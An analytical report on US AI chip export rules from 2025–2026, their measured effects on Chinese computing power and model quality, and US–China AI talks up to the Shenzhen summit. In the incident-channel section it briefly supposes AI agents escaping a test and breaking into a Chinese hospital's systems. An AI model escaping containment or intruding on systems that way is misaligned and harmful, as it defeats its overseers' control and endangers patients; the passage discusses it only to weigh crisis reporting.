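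In September 2025 BIS also applied its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the change in November as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. BIS made the legal change on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second, as long as they were already on sale in the United States. BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

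An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions. The main ones are:

- The sale must not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The chips must not be for military, intelligence or weapons use, and the buyer must keep such users from reaching them remotely.
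- The exporter must give BIS a list of customers in China and seven other places who will rent the chips over the internet.
- Sales of each product to China must stay within a volume cap.

BIS caps the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The count starts when the product first went on sale, so years of past American sales would allow a large export at once. The cap would then rise slowly as American customers moved on to newer chips.

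The requirement to test the chips in the United States also gives the government a way to collect the 25% of sales that Trump wanted it to receive. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the chips have to come from Taiwan to America for testing, so the government can charge a 25% tariff when they arrive.

One licence condition could make it harder to release open-weight models. If a Chinese cloud company buys the chips and rents them out, its customers need BIS's approval to share the weights of models trained on those chips with any user not named in the licence. Read literally, the condition would require a start-up that trained a model on rented H200s to get American permission before publishing the weights. BIS would have great difficulty proving which chips a developer had used.

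### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Renting chips abroad was legal because BIS had not treated it as an export. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model remotely on Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia.

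The new rule came out during a scandal about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and that some of the chips may have gone to China. House Democrats have asked for records of the government's investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

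Work on the rule probably began before the scandal, since officials could hardly have written 132 pages in four days, and Wiley describes the rule as long awaited. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal, which may be true of when it was published. BIS, unusually, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The rule also does not obviously address the allegation against Megaspeed, which is that chips physically reached China, because sending them there already required a licence.

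BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule depends on where the customer comes from, so a data centre in Norway would be covered if it rented enough chips to Alibaba. Johnson's article mistakenly places the controlled data centres in the embargoed countries.

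"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A customer who rented exactly this much and used the chips at 40% of their top speed would need more than five years to perform 10^26 8-bit operations, the amount at which California's frontier law begins to apply. The threshold therefore covers a good deal of work far from the frontier.

A company might try to stay below the threshold by spreading the work over several sites, so the rule counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance their workloads as one. Separate providers without such links would presumably count separately, so a Chinese developer could still rent 700 H200s from each of several companies. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could run many smaller experiments or serve customers.

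The licence requirement also applies when the use of the chips changes. A data centre that bought chips for European customers needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese customer, even if it was not the chips' original buyer. Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the rule has no minimum share of American content.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption will be hard to police because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell which they are doing.

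BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. This part of the rule is more relevant to the Megaspeed allegations, since it lets BIS examine a buyer in Singapore before the chips leave. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions or tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

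Another part of the new rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign foundries. Since January 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show that a chip is not controlled.

BIS gives a broader reason for these controls than it did in 2022. It says access to this much computing power could help a foreign government develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

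### When the November rule takes effect

Under BIS's text, the rule took effect on publication on 19 November 2026. Its 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies before that date and want to continue. Press accounts described the 90 days differently. Inquisitr reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days, while Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences.

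| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule is published and takes effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day allowance ends for some shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres must have a licence to go on serving Chinese companies above the threshold |

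BIS calls this an "interim final" rule, so it already binds companies, but BIS may revise it after reading the comments. Data centres that miss the February deadline "face future export restrictions", a vaguer threat than a fine. Morrison Foerster consider some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable, so companies may challenge them.

### The charge of incoherence

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the H200 policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable when it came out in January. Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that the sales would speed up China's military modernisation. The critics mainly object that the government describes advanced chips as a danger in Chinese hands, yet licenses the sale of chips more than three times over its old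 limit.

The November rule makes this complaint stronger. BIS lists its main changes in the summary, and a change to the H200 policy is not among them. A Chinese company that wants to use H200s for civilian work therefore faces different treatment depending on where they are:

| Where the H200s are | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|
| In China, shipped from the United States | Case by case, with the January conditions |
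| In the Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| In a Malaysian company's data centre, with the Chinese company renting more than about 760 | Case by case |

BIS is strictest about the Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, which is odd because Malaysian and American officials could inspect that site more easily than one in China. In the example of a million American sales, the cap would let Nvidia send China about 660 times the computing power that triggers a licence under the November rule.

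The two rules can be partly reconciled. The January conditions on volume and testing apply only to chips exported from the United States to China and Macau, so a Chinese company that bought H200s through Malaysia would avoid them. The B200 also exceeds the January limits, and without the November rule Chinese companies could have rented it abroad. BIS may have wanted to keep all Chinese access within a system where it can count the chips and choose the users.

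The administration has defended the H200 policy mainly on commercial grounds. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that if Chinese companies could not buy American chips, they would buy Huawei's instead, and Huawei would use the money to catch up. Trump said the policy would protect national security and American jobs, and that it did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

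This reply works only if Chinese companies would otherwise buy enough Huawei chips to matter, and if the H200 is good enough to tempt them but too old to help them catch up with American developers. The second condition is hard to meet because the performance that makes a chip attractive to developers also makes it useful for training strong models. The cap, at half of American sales, is a loose limit on the total. The promise that no military user will benefit relies largely on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter, since the American laboratory tests the chips before they leave and cannot see who uses them afterwards.

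## What the chip rules have changed in China

BIS wrote the chip rules to limit China's computing power, so an effect should appear there first. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls are about AI and the compute it needs, not semiconductors for their own sake. On that view, Nvidia's lost sales and Huawei's new factories matter only if they change what Chinese developers can build.

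### How much computing power China has

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate comes from the American research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, reached it in four steps:

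1. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling shows how much power a building can use. Four buildings came to 286 megawatts.
2. They looked for signs of activity, such as vapour above a cooling tower or moving fans, and judged that three of the four were running.
3. They assumed that Huawei had filled these with the chips it was selling about four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
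4. They converted the total into "H100-equivalents", counting each 910C as 0.76 of an Nvidia H100.

Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has between 3% and 12% of its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

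An H100-equivalent compares only the top speed of two chips, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. It leaves out memory, connections and software. Epoch AI has called the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", so the 7% figure may make Horinger look stronger than it is.

One site is also a poor guide to a country's total computing power, since China could spread its chips across more sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, or roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

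*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplied the speed of each company's chips by the number produced and found that Huawei would make about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI's longer report on Huawei puts Nvidia's supply of usable memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, the 2028 figures imply that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

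The 2026 memory gap looks too large to be consistent with a 25-fold overall gap. Huawei may still be using foreign memory it stockpiled before the ban. If so, its position could worsen before it improves.

Supporters of the controls sometimes claim more than these figures support. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. Huawei starts from a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output, so a hundredfold increase would take it to four times what Nvidia produces now. CFR's claim therefore holds only if Nvidia's output also grows more than eightfold.

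### What Huawei's chips can do

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (叶, 2026), DeepSeek said the system was already serving many users. With requests averaging 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds. The model then produced 138 tokens a second, and each chip earned 118 yuan an hour, about $17, at off-peak prices.

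These figures come from DeepSeek itself and cover revenue, not profit, but they are still good evidence that Huawei's chips can run a popular service quickly. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic those chips handle, and its software also supports Nvidia chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework* (2026) reported in October.

Training a frontier model is harder than running one, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, and Graylin's report from Shanghai in July suggests that they still do.

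In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A year later Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That shortage is hard to reconcile with the executive's claim.

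### How far Chinese models trail

The gap between the best Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in computing power.

| Measure | What it compares | Period | Average or latest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best models overall | To October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
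| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) separately counted the days that open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved, and found Amazon's open model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Open models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models because Chinese companies make the leading ones, but this leaves out the models those companies keep closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

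Chinese models' lag behind American ones shortened around the end of 2024 and has shown no clear trend since. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, outscored OpenAI's o1-mini four months after o1-mini came out. No Chinese model outscored OpenAI's stronger o1 until Alibaba's Qwen3 did in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. Qwen3 also outscored a four-month-old version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's 14-month maximum must therefore refer to an American model released before September 2024.

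The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, and the main Chinese models released over the next five months scored about the same. Meanwhile, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154. Epoch AI found that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so that nine-point gap represented nearly eight months of progress. Each score is uncertain by around three points either way, so small differences mean little.

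This is also why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) was only half right. It predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept its lead in computing power. The United States kept that lead, but Chinese models did not catch up.

Benchmarks can also hide part of a gap. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a fixed set of tests misleads when applied to several years of models. For example, once the leading models get nearly everything right on an old test, a weaker model can appear to catch up while falling behind on harder work. On the other hand, the paper says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

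### Why Beijing turned down chips it had asked for

After loosening its H200 rules in January 2026, the United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but few of the chips reached mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to Reuters' sources, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

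Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200's Hopper generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Kress gave no reason. The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to only $4,000 a chip, far below the price of an H200. Nvidia may have booked some of the sales in other quarters or not yet counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated the size of the stockpile.

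Chinese companies were interested in Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the American rules allow.

A Chinese company training a model this year wants the best chip it can get, but the government also has to consider what happens if Washington reverses its policy, as it did twice over the H20 in 2025. If the government let Alibaba build its business on H200s, the next American president could disrupt that business.

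Huawei also needs customers, because its software improves when thousands of engineers use it and report problems. They have little reason to use it while Nvidia's chips are available. Each company pays for its own switch, but the whole Chinese chip industry benefits, so few would switch early unless the government pushed them.

Beijing appears to be rationing H200s rather than refusing them. The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy a limited number for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese chips where possible for running models. This reserves the foreign chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the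 mainland. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

Chinese officials can object to America's power to cut off the supply of Nvidia chips and, for the same reason, avoid relying on that supply when it returns. Their complaints about export controls were therefore never quite a request for more chips. Avoiding the chips means giving up considerable computing power. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the chips reported in Hong Kong would provide about seven times the computing power of Horinger.

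### Smuggled and rented computing

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of China's supply to count. Reuters' sources said that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries, but gave no number. Sellers were also offering servers with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips for more than 20 million yuan. Some smuggled chips are evidently getting in, but the high prices suggest that buyers want far more than smugglers can supply.

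Chinese companies are renting computing power in foreign data centres equivalent to about 1 million H100 chips in 2026, and this could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. If the 2026 figure is right, they rent more computing power abroad than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March could provide.

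The estimate is uncertain, however. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently do not tell the US government either. Also, the 2027 forecast came out in October, before BIS restricted these rentals.

### Effects on safety work

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips makes Chinese AI less safe in two ways. Developers with too little computing power use it to train models and serve customers, which leaves less for safety tests. They also publish their models' weights so that other companies can run the models for them.

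There is little direct evidence for the claim about testing. Nobody has published how much compute Chinese developers devote to safety, or whether that amount rises when they get more chips. Ordinary tests need little compute compared with training, and even DeepSeek, which complains of a chip shortage, paid Concordia AI for an outside assessment. The shortage could matter more for work that needs more compute, such as retraining a copy of a model to remove its safeguards and then testing it.

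The claim about open release is more plausible, because Webster's account of overstretched start-ups supports it. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, also links the boom in open models to the change in chip supply, but does not measure the effect. But Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed despite the same shortage, and Amazon published Ergo's weights even though it has no such shortage. Scarce chips probably encourage some Chinese companies to publish their models, but commercial strategy and government support would also encourage them to do so.

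### What would have happened without the controls

None of these measurements shows what the controls caused, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to American chips after 2022. China already wanted its own chip industry before then, so the rules don't explain all of Huawei's progress. Chinese developers have also learned from American models, sometimes by training on their answers (distillation). Learning this way could keep the capability gap small even if the controls were doing serious damage.

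The controls also kept changing, but the H800s and H20s that Chinese companies bought legally still work. A model released in 2026 may therefore have been built with chips bought under rules that Washington abandoned years earlier.

Two explanations each fit part of the record. One is that the controls work slowly, doing more damage as Chinese companies use up their old chips and need more computing power. The other is that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency by giving its chipmakers a protected market and a reason to hurry.

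| Explanation | Prediction | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controls work slowly | China stays far behind in computing power | Met |
| | Chinese models fall further behind | Not met since 2024 |
| Controls speed self-sufficiency | Companies move live services to Chinese chips | Met at DeepSeek, on an unknown scale |
| | Beijing limits purchases of American chips | Met |
| | Huawei closes the gap with Nvidia in output | Not met |
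| | Developers train frontier models on Chinese chips alone | Little evidence so far |

Beijing's import limits and Washington's rules both raise the price of H200s, so the high price is not clear evidence for either explanation. Beijing might also have come to prefer domestic chips without the controls, though probably later and with less harm to its own companies.

The evidence that the controls are slowly hurting Chinese AI is strongest for computing power and weakest for the models, which the controls are meant to affect. Supporters can reply that Chinese developers kept up by renting computing power, smuggling chips and distilling American models, and that the effect will appear once those routes close. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes American moves against all three in November and forecasts that the American lead will grow to nine months, from between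 three and six. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as an upper limit.

Events in 2027 should test these forecasts. If the rental rule holds and the lag on Epoch AI's index grows to nine months, the case that the controls do their damage slowly will be much stronger. If a Chinese company trains a model entirely on Huawei chips and stays within four months of the frontier, it will be hard to argue that the controls are holding Chinese AI back. Both explanations could also be right if the controls slow Chinese developers this decade but leave them with a stronger chip industry in the next.

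## What happened to US–China AI talks as the chip rules changed

Between October 2023 and November 2026, the United States tightened its chip rules, loosened them and tightened them again. Over the same period, the American and Chinese governments held two confirmed rounds of official talks on AI, and their presidents discussed it at several summits. The table lists the main export control decisions, including China's, alongside the diplomatic meetings.

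| Date | Export controls | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the 2022 chip rules | |
| 1 November 2023 | | China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI |
| 14 May 2024 | | Talks in Geneva |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi make a statement on nuclear weapons |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory | |
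| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the diffusion rule | |
| April to July 2025 | Washington blocks the H20, then promises licences | |
| 29 September 2025 | BIS extends its restrictions to firms that listed companies own | |
| 9 October 2025 | China announces new rare-earth controls | |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in Busan, and both sides then suspend their autumn measures | |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS allows case-by-case sales of the H200 | |
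| May 2026 | BIS issues guidance on Chinese companies abroad (31 May) | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold AI talks |
| 20–23 September 2026 | Both sides agree to extend the trade truce to January | First AI dialogue, during trade talks |
| 25 September 2026 | | The White House announces the incident channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| 16 October 2026 | China proposes licences for exports of AI technology | |
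| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule on rented chips | |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### From Bletchley to Lima

The rules announced in October 2023 ended unrestricted sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China. Two weeks after the announcement, a Chinese vice-minister went to Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, alongside the United States and 26 other countries. On 15 November, the same week the chip rules took effect, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should talk about AI.

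Diplomats and security officials led the talks in Geneva the following May. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had revoked some of the licences that let American companies sell chips to Huawei. In Geneva, the American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office eight months later.

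Differences over what to discuss and the approaching American election are more likely reasons for the lack of a second round than the chip restrictions, although China complained about the restrictions in Geneva. When Beijing breaks off talks to punish Washington, it usually says so. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and gave American arms sales to Taiwan as the reason, but it announced nothing similar about the AI talks.

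The two presidents returned to the subject in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two countries' most precise agreement on AI, because it names a single decision. It required little of either side, since the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022 and the statement gave neither country a way to check the other's command systems. Its main value was that China made the commitment publicly for the first time.

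Sixteen days later, BIS restricted exports of the memory that Chinese companies need for AI chips. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment, but it did not withdraw from the nuclear statement.

### Rare earths and the Busan truce

The two governments held no official AI talks in 2025, but they bargained over export controls. Washington had long insisted that these were a national security matter and not negotiable. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, a translation of an essay by the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, dates the change in Washington's position to talks in London in June 2025. A few weeks earlier, the United States had told three makers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers, reportedly because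 China was slow to resume exports of rare earths. These metals are used in the magnets in electric motors and many weapons, and China produces most of the world's supply. In London, China agreed to approve qualified applications for export licences, and the United States agreed to lift several restrictions.

The arrangement did not last. On 12 September BIS added 23 Chinese companies to its Entity List. China opened two investigations into American chip trade the next day, but the negotiators still met in Madrid on 14 September.

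On 29 September BIS announced that any company at least half-owned by listed companies would face the same restrictions as its owners. According to Cui, this raised the number of Chinese organisations under American controls from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Some American companies could no longer tell whether they were allowed to deal with their suppliers.

China replied on 9 October with controls on rare earths, battery materials and related equipment. It copied the American ownership rule and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths or technology. BIS has long claimed similar authority over foreign chips.

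American officials said the Chinese measures were unexpected. Cui calls them a reciprocal response and counts about 20 new American restrictions in the three weeks after the Madrid talks. He sits on an advisory group of China's commerce ministry, and his essay plays down the reach of the Chinese rules, which could also affect companies with no interest in chips, such as a German carmaker that needs magnets. But the dates he gives show that China was responding to an American move.

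Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States then suspended the ownership rule, and China suspended its October controls, most of which had not yet taken effect. Washington had suspended an export control in return for minerals, not for anything related to AI safety. The rules on AI chips did not change.

### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, four months after BIS opened the way for H200 sales. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry gave no date or agenda.

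The H200 decision came before China agreed to talk, but it was probably not much of an incentive, because Beijing was holding up purchases of the chip at the time. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* offers a better explanation. In it, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says she thinks part of the momentum came from Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype, or as an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build such tools and keep them to themselves, leaving Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems exposed.

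That worry gave China a reason to discuss cyberattacks and crisis communication whatever happened to the chip rules. On the American side, former officials valued the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Each government may have wanted to talk partly to learn about the other's AI capabilities.

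The visit did less to ease the dispute over export controls. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo wrote that the visit's central purpose was to reaffirm the Busan pledge against major escalation, and that this did not appear to happen. The plan for AI talks stayed in place after BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies abroad about two weeks later, but this was a mild test because the guidance only restated an old rule.

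By September, OpenAI was also calling for governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats, and both OpenAI and Anthropic said they were slowing some of their development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### The September dialogue

The first dialogue took place during a round of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported it on 24 September, quoting China's commerce ministry. The ministry later said the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng leads it for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States.

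The Chinese foreign ministry had led China's side in Geneva. In October 2026 a Bloomberg reporter, apparently unaware that the dialogue had already met, asked when it would hold its first meeting. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokesperson, told the reporter to ask the department responsible.

Moving AI into the trade talks has advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent meet often and have direct access to their presidents, whereas the Geneva delegations never met again. The trade teams had held eight rounds of talks since 2025, so the AI dialogue did not need a new channel.

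The drawback is that the trade teams have to divide their attention between AI and everything else they discuss. The commerce ministry's summary of the September round lists AI as one of ten topics, alongside coal, farm goods, banking and passenger flights, and includes three sentences on it. Neither official runs an agency that tests models. The mechanism also handles the truce on export controls, so a quarrel over chips or rare earths would involve the same people who are supposed to discuss AI risk.

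### What the incident channel would need

The White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" late on 25 September. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people had compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". He adds that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

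An American company's AI agents could plausibly break out of a test and get into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might suspect the American government. A quick message that it was an accident, with technical details to help stop the agents, could prevent retaliation.

The American government would first have to know about the accident. Private companies run the AI models, whereas the governments on the Cold War hotline controlled their own weapons. California's reporting rules would usually not cover an escape that hurt nobody. The Chinese hospital would have to report the attack within hours, so Beijing might find out before Washington did. The channel would work much better if each country first required its own developers to report escapes quickly.

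Communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon. CBS News reported that the two sides also agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may help with AI incidents too, because one that looked like an attack would soon involve the armed forces.

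Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition. An alert channel suits both governments because it would not require either to slow down AI development.

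### Three days before Shenzhen

Relations were already less friendly by early November. In a video call with Bessent and the US trade representative on 6 November, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The report does not mention AI, even though He and Bessent lead the dialogue on it.

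Bessent was more hopeful in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue and the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would go further than an alert channel, but it could be awkward because the American government keeps its new tests of hacking ability classified and China's compulsory tests do not cover hacking.

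On 16 November BIS filed the rule against renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. The same day a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. She objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, but about the summit she said only that the two sides were in contact.

The meeting went ahead on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect, with AI still on the agenda. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They talked for about an hour.

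### Two accounts of what the leaders agreed

The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He called it one of the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

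| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round after September | "By November 2026" | In November, before the end of the month |
| Military AI, Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomous AI in major actions | No mention |
| AI in general, Shenzhen | American laboratories must keep their lead | Coordinate on risks and keep AI under human control |

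The difference in terms is mostly harmless. Xinhua used "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's words and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's, so China has not really adopted "super intelligence", the term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use.

The accounts differ more seriously on military AI. Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and Xinhua may have reported it only as the general phrase about human control, or Xi may have repeated his usual phrase and Bessent may have taken it as a military commitment. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell which happened. China had already promised in its 2025 white paper to keep weapons under human control, so it would have had little reason to refuse the agreement or to hide it.

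Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would prevent a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically. The second would allow a commander to approve an operation and then let AI choose hundreds of targets. The 2024 nuclear statement was much narrower, but an officer in either country would know which decision it covered.

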